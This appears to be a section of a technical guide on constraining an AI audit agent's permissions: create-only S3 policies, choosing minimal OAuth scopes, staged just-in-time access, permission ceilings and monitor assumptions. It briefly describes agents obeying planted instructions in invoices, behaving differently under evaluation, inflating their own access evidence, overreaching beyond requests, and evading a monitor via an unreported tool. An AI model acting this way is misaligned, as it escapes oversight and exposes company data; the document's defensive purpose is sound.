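The audit agent can propose corrections instead of posting them and still do most of the work, which is finding the error and working out the entry. It files a ticket with the accounts, amount, reason and workpaper number, and an accountant checks the proposal and posts it under their own name. If each correction takes an accountant five minutes, 30 small errors in a quarter would take two and a half hours. This also fits the IIA's standards, under which auditors may recommend a specific correction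 but management is responsible for making it.

An accountant with 30 proposals to review may still approve the last 20 without reading them properly. The agent may also be inclined to accept its own reasoning when it later tests the entries that came from its proposals. The accountant should therefore put the ticket number in each entry's description, so that a human auditor can find these entries and test a few.

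### A storage policy for create-only workpapers

The security team can use the storage service to enforce the limits on the workpaper folder. The policy below is for Amazon S3, the cloud storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and a bucket policy sets out who can do what with them. This policy adapts examples from AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, and its account number and names are invented.

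```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CreateAndReadBack",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/audit-agent"},
      "Action": ["s3:PutObject", "s3:GetObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-workpapers/2026-Q3/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoOverwriting",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/audit-agent"},
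      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-workpapers/*",
      "Condition": {
        "Null": {"s3:if-none-match": "true"},
        "Bool": {"s3:ObjectCreationOperation": "true"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoDeleting",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/audit-agent"},
      "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"],
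      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-workpapers/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` is the edition of the policy language, not the date of this policy. The `Statement` list contains the rules. In each rule, `Sid` is a label for human readers, `Effect` is whether the rule allows or denies access, `Principal` identifies the agent's service account, `Action` lists the operations, and `Resource` lists the files they apply to. The asterisk stands for every file under that path.

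`CreateAndReadBack` lets the agent upload files to this quarter's folder and read them back, which it needs to do when drafting the report. On its own, this rule would also let the agent overwrite files, because S3 uses the same `PutObject` permission to create a file and to replace one.

`NoOverwriting` removes that possibility. An upload request can include a header called `If-None-Match`, which makes S3 check that no file with the same name exists before it accepts the upload, as AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains. The `Null` condition is true when the header is missing, so the rule denies any upload that skips the check. Bucket owners have been able to require the header since November 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024).

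The `Bool` condition lets the agent upload large files in parts. The requests that send the parts can't include the header, so the condition exempts them and applies the rule only to the request that creates the finished file.

AWS's own create-only example allows uploads that include the header but has no `Deny` rule. That works until an administrator gives the account a general upload permission in another policy, because AWS adds permissions together. A denial overrides every permission, so the version above would still prevent overwriting.

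`NoDeleting` covers current files and their older versions, and it also supports the rule against overwriting. In a bucket that keeps old versions, an ordinary deletion only hides the file behind a delete marker. OVHcloud, whose storage service is S3-compatible, documents that an upload with the `If-None-Match` check succeeds when the current version is a delete marker. An agent that could delete could therefore hide a workpaper and save a different one under the same name.

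If the agent's software makes new versions by copying old files, the team should test before the audit run that it can do so and that it still can't overwrite anything. According to AWS's page on these policies, copying into the bucket fails even with the header. That may be out of date, because AWS News' *Amazon S3 adds conditional write functionality to copy operations* (2025) reports that copies now accept the header.

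The policy restricts only the agent, so an administrator or a manager with access could still replace a workpaper. Bucket versioning, which the team has to switch on, keeps the earlier copy when anyone overwrites a file. Object Lock, a bucket setting that requires versioning, prevents anyone from permanently deleting a version before a set date. It doesn't stop someone from saving a newer version on top, so the agent still needs the `NoOverwriting` rule.

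Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the protection, whereas in compliance mode nobody can, including the owner of the AWS account. NIST's catalogue makes a similar distinction for logs, classing single-use recordable discs as write-once but not USB drives with a protection switch. Compliance mode is the better choice for finished workpapers, but if the agent saves confidential payroll details by mistake, the company can't delete them until the retention period ends. The team could use governance mode for the first audit run and switch to compliance mode once it knows what the agent tends to save.

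Only the bucket's owner can attach a policy to it, so the bucket should belong to an AWS account that internal audit controls. Nobody in the accounting department should be able to administer it.

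## Choosing between permission sets that would each do the job

The agent needs six reads and three writes, but the security team can't always grant exactly those. It can in the company's own database, because an administrator writes each view to fit. Cloud services usually offer a fixed catalogue of permissions, each covering a set of operations the vendor chose. Microsoft advises developers to request the least privileged permissions their software needs, which is hard to do when several permissions would work and none is clearly the least privileged.

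### When one grant is smaller than another

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines the problem using sets. A task T is a set of operations. The footprint of a grant F, written A(F), contains every operation that at least one of its permissions allows. The grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the whole task:

T ⊆ A(F)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Grant F is smaller than grant G if A(F) ⊆ A(G) and A(G) contains something that A(F) does not. A sufficient grant is minimal if no sufficient grant is smaller.

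Suppose the agent has to read journal lines and the approval log, and the company's software comes with three ready-made roles, invented here for illustration.

| Operation | Ledger analyst | Records reader | Finance administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read journal lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the approval log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Save shared reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read payroll records | No | Yes | No |
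| Post journal entries | No | No | Yes |

All three roles are sufficient. Finance administrator is not minimal, because it allows everything ledger analyst does and also allows posting. Ledger analyst and records reader are both minimal. Ledger analyst adds an unnecessary write permission and records reader adds unnecessary access to payroll data, so neither set of permissions contains the other. Xu calls such grants incomparable, and there is no reason to pick one over the other on least privilege alone.

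A role that allowed only the two reads would be the one to choose. Every sufficient grant must include the whole task, so a grant whose footprint is exactly T is contained in all the others and is the only minimum. The PostgreSQL views made such a grant possible for the agent's reads, so there was no need to choose between permission sets there.

### The BigQuery example

Suppose the manufacturer kept its data warehouse in BigQuery and the agent had to read project metadata, such as which projects (Google's containers for data and settings) its account can see. Xu found two minimal grants for this task, each a single OAuth scope.

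| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (operations) allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

`bigquery` is the better choice for a team mainly worried about leaks, because an agent following a planted instruction would have far fewer places to look for confidential data. If the main worry is unwanted changes, `cloud-platform.read-only` is better because it allows fewer than half as many methods that change something. The two risks overlap somewhat, since an account that can change who has access to a dataset can also leak it.

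A read-only scope may appear to allow changes partly because of how Xu identified them. Xu used the HTTP verb, the word in a web request that normally shows whether it fetches or modifies something, but Google uses a modifying verb for some read-only methods that need a detailed request. Xu excluded methods that looked like reads, but a few may remain among the 61.

The team should check the current documentation before choosing, because there may be a better option. Google Cloud also lists the scope `bigquery.readonly` as valid for listing projects and for looking up a project's service account, though Xu's example does not mention it. If this scope allows only part of what `bigquery` allows, as its name suggests, then `bigquery` is not minimal. If it also allows only part of what `cloud-platform.read-only` allows, it is better than both. Google Cloud lists it as valid for running queries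 too, which is most of what the audit agent would do.

### How scopes and roles combine

A scope is only one of the limits on a Google service account. Google Cloud's *Service accounts* explains that when software runs on one of Google's virtual machines, the machine's scopes and the account's roles must both allow an operation. The roles come from Identity and Access Management (IAM), Google's system for deciding which accounts can do what. If an account has several roles, their permissions add up, according to Google Cloud's *BigQuery IAM roles and permissions*. The result is an intersection, written ∩, which keeps only what both sets contain:

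allowed operations = (operations the scopes allow) ∩ (operations the roles allow)

In Google's example, an account has an administrator role for stored files but runs on a machine with a read-only storage scope. By default, requests from Google's command-line tool and client libraries cannot modify the files. In the opposite case, an account with the very broad `cloud-platform` scope and three narrow roles can do only what those roles allow.

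The choice of scope therefore matters much less if the team sets the roles carefully. Administrators can grant a BigQuery role on a single table or view, so the agent's role could cover only the audit views. If the agent has no roles in other services, the broader `cloud-platform.read-only` scope would give it little or no additional access.

The scope would still help if someone gave the account the wrong role. If it were an editing role, a read-only scope should block most of the changes. If it were a role in an unrelated service, the `bigquery` scope would be more likely to block its use.

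Google's advice on scopes differs between products. For virtual machines, it describes scopes as a legacy method and recommends setting the full `cloud-platform` scope and relying on roles. For Bigtable, a Google database, Google Cloud's *Bigtable OAuth scopes* recommends the most restrictive scopes that support the application. The audit agent's needs are stable enough for the team to narrow both its scopes and its roles. But the roles have to be safe on their own, because a virtual machine's scopes do not apply to calls that use gRPC, a common protocol for communication between programs.

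A read-only Google token would not stop the agent from saving its workpapers. Those are in Amazon S3, which has its own policy.

### How often there is no single minimum

Xu used tables that the two vendors publish to measure how common the problem is. Google's table lists the valid scopes for each method, and Google's *Use the Discovery API* leaves the choice among them to the developer. Xu collected 23,852 methods from 517 Google APIs (an API is the set of operations a service offers to other software). Of the methods that had any scope, 46% had more than one, and the maximum was 73.

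The other table covers Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 and related services. It has 919 permissions and 22,305 endpoint bindings, which record which permissions allow each operation.

Neither table contains tasks, so Xu generated them. Each Google task consisted of all the methods for one kind of resource, and each Graph task of endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. A program then found every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

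| Tasks | Number | Share with no single minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, for a signed-in work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, for software with no user signed in | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource each | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The figure for personal accounts rests on only 24 tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer-grained scopes.

The audit agent most closely resembles software that runs with no user signed in. Microsoft's *Permissions overview* explains that an administrator must consent to permissions for such software, and that software holding `Files.Read.All` can read any file in the organization. If the manufacturer's document store were in Microsoft 365, that permission would defeat the purpose of the release program. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) notes that SharePoint,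 Microsoft's document service, has introduced narrower permissions for sites, files and folders. The team should check whether one of these can cover only the release folder.

These percentages do not measure how often a working agent would face the choice, because none of the tasks came from deployed agents. A Google task could include methods that create or delete a resource, but an auditor usually wants only the methods that read it. The results also depend on what a vendor's table records. When Xu generated 1,500 tasks from 1,263 API descriptions in a public collection, every task had only one minimum permission set, mostly because those descriptions record how callers prove their identity rather than what they may do.

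Xu also did not model limits on individual resources, such as a role that covers one table. Xu argues that a finer-grained model could only reveal more incomparable permissions, so the study undercounts them. That is right for a fixed catalogue, but a team that writes its own roles and views can often avoid the choice.

When more than one grant would do the job, the choice can greatly affect how many operations the software is allowed to perform. For half of the sets of competing grants on Google, the widest grant allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest. For half of the sets in the two larger groups of Graph tasks, it allowed more than three times as many. Software that edits messages in a Microsoft Teams channel can hold a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or a different minimal grant that allows 265.

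### Measuring the risk of each grant

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but Xu found that these levels often don't distinguish between minimal grants. For example, an application can list and create OAuth permission grants, the records of what each application may do, with either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4.

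Microsoft could reasonably put even the 11-endpoint permission at its highest level, because an account that can create permission grants may be able to give an application much wider access. The audit agent's list of forbidden writes already rules out both permissions.

In the two larger groups of Graph tasks, both grants had the same level in 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs. The same was true of about 61% of pairs in which one grant was smaller. Much of the problem is therefore that four levels are too few. Xu also tried a five-level scale modelled on FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether agents pick over-privileged tools. Versions of that scale gave both grants the same level in 90.7% to 98.7% of the incomparable Google pairs.

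Xu proposes reporting four measures instead of one level: how many operations a grant allows, how many of them change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes any administrative functions. Which grant was smaller depended on the measure for 28.7% of incomparable pairs on Google. On Graph, the same was true of 23.4% of pairs for signed-in work users and 15.7% for software acting alone. Combining the four measures into a single score would hide these differences, because the result would depend on how they were weighted.

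A more detailed permission catalogue does not always settle the choice. In August 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros reported on three new Graph permissions, including `AppRegistration.Create`, which lets software register new applications without the much broader `Application.ReadWrite.All`. In Xu's data, the new permission forms part of another incomparable pair. Software can manage application registrations with `Application.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something, or with `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All`, which together reach 297 endpoints but only 20 that change anything. Most administrators would probably accept the extra read access to avoid 133 endpoints that change something.

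A new permission removes the choice only if it covers the task and lies inside both competing footprints. In principle, a vendor can always create one by allowing only the operations the two footprints share. Xu estimates that this would be a fairly natural intermediate permission in 41.3% to 66.9% of incomparable pairs, depending on the catalogue. In many of the other pairs, it would have to span services that the vendor keeps separate.

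None of the four measures accounts for how sensitive the data is. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 applications from Google's marketplace and found that a single permitted operation can return more data than the application needs. The scheduling service Doodle, for instance, shows only when people are free, but it receives the titles and descriptions of their calendar events. For the audit agent, one query on a table of salaries could do more harm than a hundred methods for managing virtual machines. As a fifth measure, the security team should therefore check whether the grant exposes any data that the six reads deliberately leave out, such as suppliers' bank details.

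### Letting a model choose

An agent could in principle request its own permissions, so Xu tested how well models choose them. Xu gave six frontier models, each from a different vendor, 285 Graph tasks. Each task came with a shuffled list of grants that would each suffice, some minimal and some larger than necessary, and the models had to pick the one that gave the least additional authority.

The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. A benchmark that checked only for minimality would give them a near-perfect score. Some of the gap may be defensible, since a model could have accepted more operations in return for fewer changes. But that trade-off can't explain the 22.1% of decisions in which another grant on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one.

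In a separate experiment where every option was minimal, the models picked the narrowest 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. With the counts, three of the models chose the narrowest almost every time, while the other three did so 53.1% to 76.5% of the time. When Xu repeated questions five times with random variation allowed, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 73.7% of cases.

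These were multiple-choice questions, but a deployed agent would have to write its own request. It might ask for too little, or for a scope that does not exist. The audit follows a written plan, so the manufacturer can avoid this risk by having its security team choose the grants before the agent starts.

### Choosing one step at a time

The team could choose the narrowest grant for the whole audit or for each step separately. Working step by step is simpler, but the narrow choices could add up to a wide grant. Suppose the agent has to read invoices and then payments, and a service offers three scopes:

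- An invoice scope allows reading invoices and supplier names.
- A payment scope allows reading payments and payroll totals.
- A purchasing scope allows reading invoices, supplier names and payments.

The narrowest scope for the invoice step is the invoice scope, and the narrowest for the payment step is the payment scope, each with two operations. Granting both gives the agent four operations, including access to payroll totals. The purchasing scope alone would cover both steps with three.

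Xu found that choosing permissions one step at a time rarely grants more than the whole workflow needs on Google's APIs. Across 23,448 generated workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single API, choosing the narrowest minimal grant at every step matched the minimum for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Even choosing the widest minimal grant at every step exceeded that minimum in only 5.5% of workflows.

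This is good evidence for working step by step within one Google service, but weaker evidence for doing so across the audit agent's whole job, which involves a warehouse, a document store and a ticket queue. Xu could not run the same test on Graph because Microsoft's table lacks the necessary structure. The team should therefore add up the separate grants once, before the audit run, and look for anything in the total that no audit test uses.

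### Showing the approver the alternatives

Xu recommends showing whoever approves a grant the other minimal grants that would also have worked. MiniScope already calculates a minimal set of permissions for an agent and prompts the user to approve it, and Xu suggests listing the alternatives in the same request.

At the manufacturer, the head of internal audit already approves the agent's views and policies and could approve its scopes too, but can't be expected to read through 565 methods. A one-page request could list the candidate scopes, the four measures for each, any sensitive data each would expose given the roles, and the security team's recommendation.

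The head could also set a rule in advance, since Xu thinks the choice depends on how much an organization fears one risk relative to another. An auditor must not alter what it audits, so a sensible rule is to prefer the grant that allows the least change, and to break ties by choosing the one that reaches fewer services. Under that rule, the team would request `bigquery.readonly` if it proves as narrow as its name suggests, and otherwise `cloud-platform.read-only` with roles limited to the audit views. The team should file the rejected options with the approval, so that an outside accountant who asks why an audit agent can reach 27 services can see the alternative.

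## Which permissions to grant at the start and which later

The agent will eventually need all nine permissions, six for reading and three for writing, but it won't need them all on its first day or on most days after that. A new agent has no logs, so its first grant can't be based on past usage, which is how security teams often build grants. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, for example, recommends a tool that drafts policies from an account's logs. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on deriving agents' roles from their tasks, notes the same problem with older methods that infer roles from past assignments.

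The manufacturer can use the audit plan instead. It gives the security team one timeline for adding permissions from quarter to quarter and another for switching them on and off within a quarter.

### From a copy of old data to the live audit

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend "phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy", starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. They advise organizations to keep evaluating the agent and to use the results to decide when to widen its access or roll it back after a failure. They set no thresholds, so the manufacturer has to choose its own. The phases and numbers below are illustrative.

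| Phase | What the agent gains | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Trial balance, journal lines and workpaper folder, on a copy of a closed quarter | The head of internal audit approves the grant |
| First live quarter | The same three on live data, plus the subledgers, bank feed and posting log | The agent finds at least 18 of 20 errors that human auditors planted in the copy, and the security team can explain every denied request |
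| Second live quarter | Sampled documents | Human auditors repeat 20 of the agent's tests and get the same results, and the agent obeys none of 20 harmless instructions hidden in test invoices |
| Third live quarter | Ticket queue and report submission | The agent has drafted its questions and report in the workpaper folder for a quarter, and human auditors found them fit to send |

A closed quarter suits the pilot because human auditors have already tested it and know what the agent should find. The company has also announced the results, so a leak would be less likely to move the share price. The agent sees little text written by outsiders at this stage, since it has no access to invoices, contracts or the messages attached to bank payments. The team can also run several pilots in a few weeks on different old quarters, instead of waiting three months between them. These can include a fourth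 quarter, which has year-end work that wouldn't appear in a usage log from an ordinary quarter.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent ignores all 20 hidden instructions, its true rate of obeying them could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The test instructions may also be cruder than a real attacker's, and the six agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluations. A pass is a reasonable basis for moving to the next phase, but each permission still needs limits in case the agent one day follows a planted instruction.

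### One quarter, stage by stage

Once the agent has all nine permissions, each is on only for the stage that uses it.

| Permission | Days of the audit run | Permission-days |
|---|---|---|
| Trial balance | 1–15 | 15 |
| Workpaper folder | 1–15 | 15 |
| Journal lines, subledgers, bank feed and posting log | 3–12 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Sampled documents | 5–9 | 5 |
| Ticket queue | 8–12 | 5 |
| Report submission | 15 | 1 |
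| Total | | 81 |

During planning, the agent sees only balances and any earlier findings a human auditor has put in its folder, so its plan can name the accounts and the kinds of entry to test, but not the specific entries. It picks those on days 3 and 4, once it can read the journal lines. The release program supplies the documents from day 5, and the agent starts asking the accountants questions on day 8. Starting on day 13, it writes the report from its workpapers. If a finding needs a journal line that no workpaper records, the workpaper is incomplete and a human should know.

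A permission-day is one permission switched on for one day. With standing access, where permissions stay on whether or not the agent uses them, the total for a quarter would be:

9 permissions × 91 days = 819 permission-days

The schedule uses 81 permission-days, about a tenth of the 819 used if every permission stays on all quarter. Of the 738 permission-days saved, 684 come from switching off all permissions during the 76 days when the agent is idle, and 54 come from switching off permissions within the run.

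Removing access on idle days mainly protects against someone who steals the agent's credentials or starts the agent without authority. A prompt injection can work only while the agent is running, so the 54 permission-days saved during the run reduce that risk more than one would expect from their number.

The measure is crude because it gives every permission the same weight, so a day of access to the trial balance counts as much as a day of access to every supplier invoice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a similar measure with weights: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or access. With those weights, standing access comes to 1,365 and the schedule to 123, or 9% of that, so the ratio hardly changes. But the weights exclude confidentiality by design, and loss of confidentiality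 is the main risk when an audit agent reads data.

Whatever the weights, counting days can also understate the risk of disclosure, which Parkinson and colleagues note can happen in seconds. An agent could read all 40,000 journal entries in minutes, so halving its ten days of access would not halve what it could leak. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding any operation whose misuse nobody can undo, or requiring approval for each use. The permission-day total is more useful as a check after the run. If the total from the logs is 140 instead of 81, a permission stayed on longer than it should have.

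Revoking a permission also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. The agent loses access to the documents after day 9, but their text may remain in the model's context, along with any instruction hidden in it. Parkinson and colleagues propose labeling any session that has handled untrusted text or sensitive data, and keeping the label until the system discards the session's context. The audit agent could start drafting on day 13 with an empty context and read only its workpapers. This helps, but a workpaper may quote the hidden instruction, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that a new session doesn't protect the agent if it reads the same material again.

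### The ceiling and the active permissions

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give a simple rule for schedules like this one. A grant has a ceiling, the fixed outer limit on what the account can ever do under it. The active permissions are the part that is on at a given moment:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The proposed permissions are those that the software around the model requests. Suppose that on day 6 it requests the seven permissions due that day and access to personnel files. Personnel files are outside the ceiling, so the intersection of the request and the ceiling contains only the seven. If the software requests report submission on day 6, the ceiling doesn't block it, because report submission is one of the nine permissions in the ceiling.

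A second rule covers that case. The software may give up permissions at any time, but it may add one only when a condition written into the grant holds. For report submission, it must be day 15 and the head of internal audit must have signed.

Good performance can be one of these conditions, but Zhang and Zhang argue that it must never raise the ceiling on the agent's access. Reconciling accounts accurately shows competence but is little evidence that the agent would resist a planted instruction. The agent also often produces the performance evidence itself, such as test results or a record of completed tasks. If it can earn more access through its own conduct, an attacker who controls it can too. The security guarantee is then only as strong as it would be if the agent already had the most access it could earn.

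Under this rule, a person can still review the agent's record and issue a new grant with a higher ceiling, just as companies routinely give more authority to employees who do well. The rule only prevents the record from raising the ceiling automatically. This is a reason for the manufacturer to give each phase its own grant. The pilot's ceiling should contain three permissions on old data, so that nothing the agent does during the pilot can give it more access.

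The same argument applies to moving between stages within a quarter. Zhang and Zhang show that a condition can keep an attacker below the ceiling only if it depends on something the agent cannot bring about. Their examples include a calendar date, a human countersignature and an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. The document folder should therefore open on day 5 because of the date, not because the agent reports that it has finished sampling.

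They also warn that permissions tend to accumulate, because the evidence that first justified a permission continues to justify it and nothing prompts the software to revoke it. They recommend dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last stage. The audit schedule does this with its end dates.

### When an old grant goes stale

A grant can become unsafe even though its permissions haven't changed, because the head of internal audit approved a particular agent doing a particular job. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that can make the approval out of date:

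- The vendor or the team replaces the model, or someone edits its instructions or long-term memory.
- The agent gains a tool, or an existing tool starts to work differently.
- The agent passes work to another agent.
- The task moves to a stage with more serious consequences.
- Text from outside, such as an email or a web page, becomes a lasting instruction.
- Someone weakens the approval rules, the logging or another safeguard.

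A change of stage is the easiest change to miss because the agent keeps the same model and tools. On day 15, it goes from writing drafts in its own folder to submitting a report that people will act on.

Zhang and Zhang want each grant to list the changes that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be within the ceiling. The manufacturer's list could include a new quarter's dates and spelling corrections in the instructions. A new model or tool would send the agent back to the pilot, which might take a few days. Microsoft likewise calls for mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially.

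A vendor that hosts a model may update it without telling customers, and Zhang and Zhang treat this as an open problem. The team can ask for a fixed model version in the contract and rerun a few of the planted-error tests before each audit run.

### What the proof assumes

Zhang and Zhang prove that if the system meets certain assumptions, no change in the agent can take its actions outside the ceilings that people have issued. The core of the proof is a chain:

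what an action does ⊆ what it requested ⊆ active permissions ⊆ ceiling

Each link needs support, and the full version of the proof makes these assumptions:

1. Every action that matters passes through a monitor, a checking system outside the agent.
2. The monitor never underestimates what the agent can currently do.
3. The monitor admits only actions that meet the terms of a valid grant.
4. An agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own permissions, and the chain of delegation is finite.
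5. The agent cannot alter the monitor, its records or its log.
6. Each action relies on a single grant, so the agent can't combine two narrow grants to justify something that neither allows.

The audit agent easily meets some of these assumptions because it cannot delegate, it has one grant at a time, and the database, storage service and queues do the checking. The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that may run tests on one machine. Its software loads a new network tool without informing the monitor, and the agent then runs a test whose output goes to an outside server. The monitor admits the test every time because running tests is permitted. A ticket system that posts corrections automatically would cause the same problem.

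The theorem also does not cover where information goes, so it does not rule out an agent quoting a confidential contract price in a ticket. The paper is purely formal and contains no measurements of how often grants go stale in practice. It gives no general method for choosing the ceiling, which for the audit agent comes from the audit plan.

### Building the schedule

Just-in-time access means granting a permission for a particular step and removing it automatically afterwards. The six agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions, and the main vendors offer tools for it.

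AWS describes three layers of permissions. The first is a role, which is an identity with a set of permissions that software takes on temporarily. A permissions boundary caps what the role can do, even if somebody later gives it a broader policy. When the agent's software takes on the role, it can supply a session policy that narrows the permissions further for the current task. The credentials it receives should expire after 15 to 60 minutes.

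An agent running around the clock for 15 days would need 360 one-hour credentials. That is too many for a person to approve one by one, so software has to issue them while people approve only the stages of the run.

A policy can also include a stage's dates. The one below lets the agent open released documents on days 5 to 9 of a run that starts on 12 October 2026. The start date and the bucket name are invented.

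```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "SampledDocumentsDays5To9",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-released-documents/2026-Q3/*",
      "Condition": {
        "DateGreaterThanEquals": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-16T00:00:00Z"},
        "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-21T00:00:00Z"}
      }
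    }
  ]
}
```

AWS compares the current time with these dates at every request, so a one-hour credential issued at 23:50 on day 9 can be used to open documents for only ten minutes. Nobody has to remember to remove the permission, which matters because temporary access with no expiry tends to become permanent.

If the team moves the agent from a permanent AWS user to a role, it also has to change all three rules in the workpapers bucket policy to name the role. The rules currently name the user, so without this change, the ones against overwriting and deleting will no longer apply to the agent.

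The data warehouse needs a different method because date conditions in PostgreSQL row policies would hide rows without causing an error. It is safer for a scheduled program to run `GRANT` when a stage starts and `REVOKE` when it ends. The program should alert someone if a `REVOKE` fails.

An expiry date works only if the system checks it when the action takes effect. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied agents that see an approval, prepare an action and carry it out later, when the approval may have been withdrawn. In one experiment, coding agents fixed bugs and prepared releases, but the approval for 12 of the releases disappeared without notice before publication. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12, while one that checked the approval at the moment of publication published none. The report queue should also check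 approval at the moment of submission, in case the head of internal audit finds a mistake on day 15 and withdraws approval while the agent is preparing its report.

Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and putting time limits on role activations, tokens or approvals. Creating a new account for every task would scatter the agent's history across many names, making it harder for an outside accountant to follow everything the agent did over several years. Microsoft also advises returning the agent automatically to a minimal baseline role when the work is complete. For the audit agent, this baseline can be no permissions between runs.

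The Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects many agents to their tools, adds scopes as the agent needs them. Its *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a small set of low-risk scopes. If the agent tries something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and lists the missing scopes, and the agent's software can request a wider token and try again. The server can list only the scopes for that operation, add others that agents commonly use with it, or add any the agent is likely to need soon. Longer lists reduce interruptions, but they would undo the audit schedule, so the manufacturer's servers should list only what the operation needs.

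Two rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) can give a token more access than the team intends. When software requests more access, it should include its earlier scopes to avoid losing them, so the audit agent's token would still cover documents on day 12. If a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs when the agent first connects, the software requests every scope the server advertises. The team can avoid both problems by having its login service issue a new token at each stage with only that stage's scopes. The specification also allows software that acts on its own behalf, as the audit agent does, to stop instead of requesting more access. Stopping is better here because the schedule already determines which permissions the agent should have.

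The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to become more important as agents keep working long after a person starts them. A refresh token lets software obtain new access tokens without asking anyone for approval. If the agent has a refresh token, that token should expire on day 15. Otherwise the agent can keep replacing its expired access tokens, and their short life won't limit its access much.

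### Who approves each step

The six agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. Microsoft recommends a named human owner for each agent's approvals. At the manufacturer, the owner is the head of internal audit, and a deputy covers absences.

Three approvals per quarter should be enough. Before day 1, the head approves the schedule, and all read permissions and access to the workpaper folder then turn on automatically on the scheduled dates. The head approves access to the ticket queue separately on day 8, after reviewing the items the agent proposes to ask about, because the accounting department can learn from each question what the audit is testing. The third approval is for report submission on day 15.

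The head of internal audit and the head of security should both sign off on any change to the ceiling, including a move to a new phase. The second signature is needed because the head of internal audit wants the report on time and so has a reason to be generous with permissions. If the change brings in more sensitive data, the person who accepted the risk in the risk register should also agree. Nobody in the accounting department should approve these changes. Anyone on the security team should be able to switch a permission off without approval.

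The approver also needs to know what the request is really for. Parkinson and colleagues advise building that explanation from facts held by the system that issues the permissions, such as the task and the exact permissions requested. An agent that has followed a planted instruction might describe its request as routine.

### Broad first grants or narrow ones

Many teams would prefer to grant every permission at the start, because an agent that lacks one overnight may do nothing until someone can grant it in the morning, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Surapani and colleagues argue that a least-privilege system should be judged partly on wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks it prevents.

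There is good evidence of approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. That figure is weaker evidence on its own, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

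Permission rules set in advance don't always stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked 40%.

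The standing rules failed mostly because they postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The study also had only 18 actions, too few to show how careful people would be after several hundred. Still, it suggests that a rule is most useful when it allows or blocks an action without asking. The audit schedule has few "ask" rules. Each permission is on during its stage and off otherwise, and only the ticket queue and the report wait for a person.

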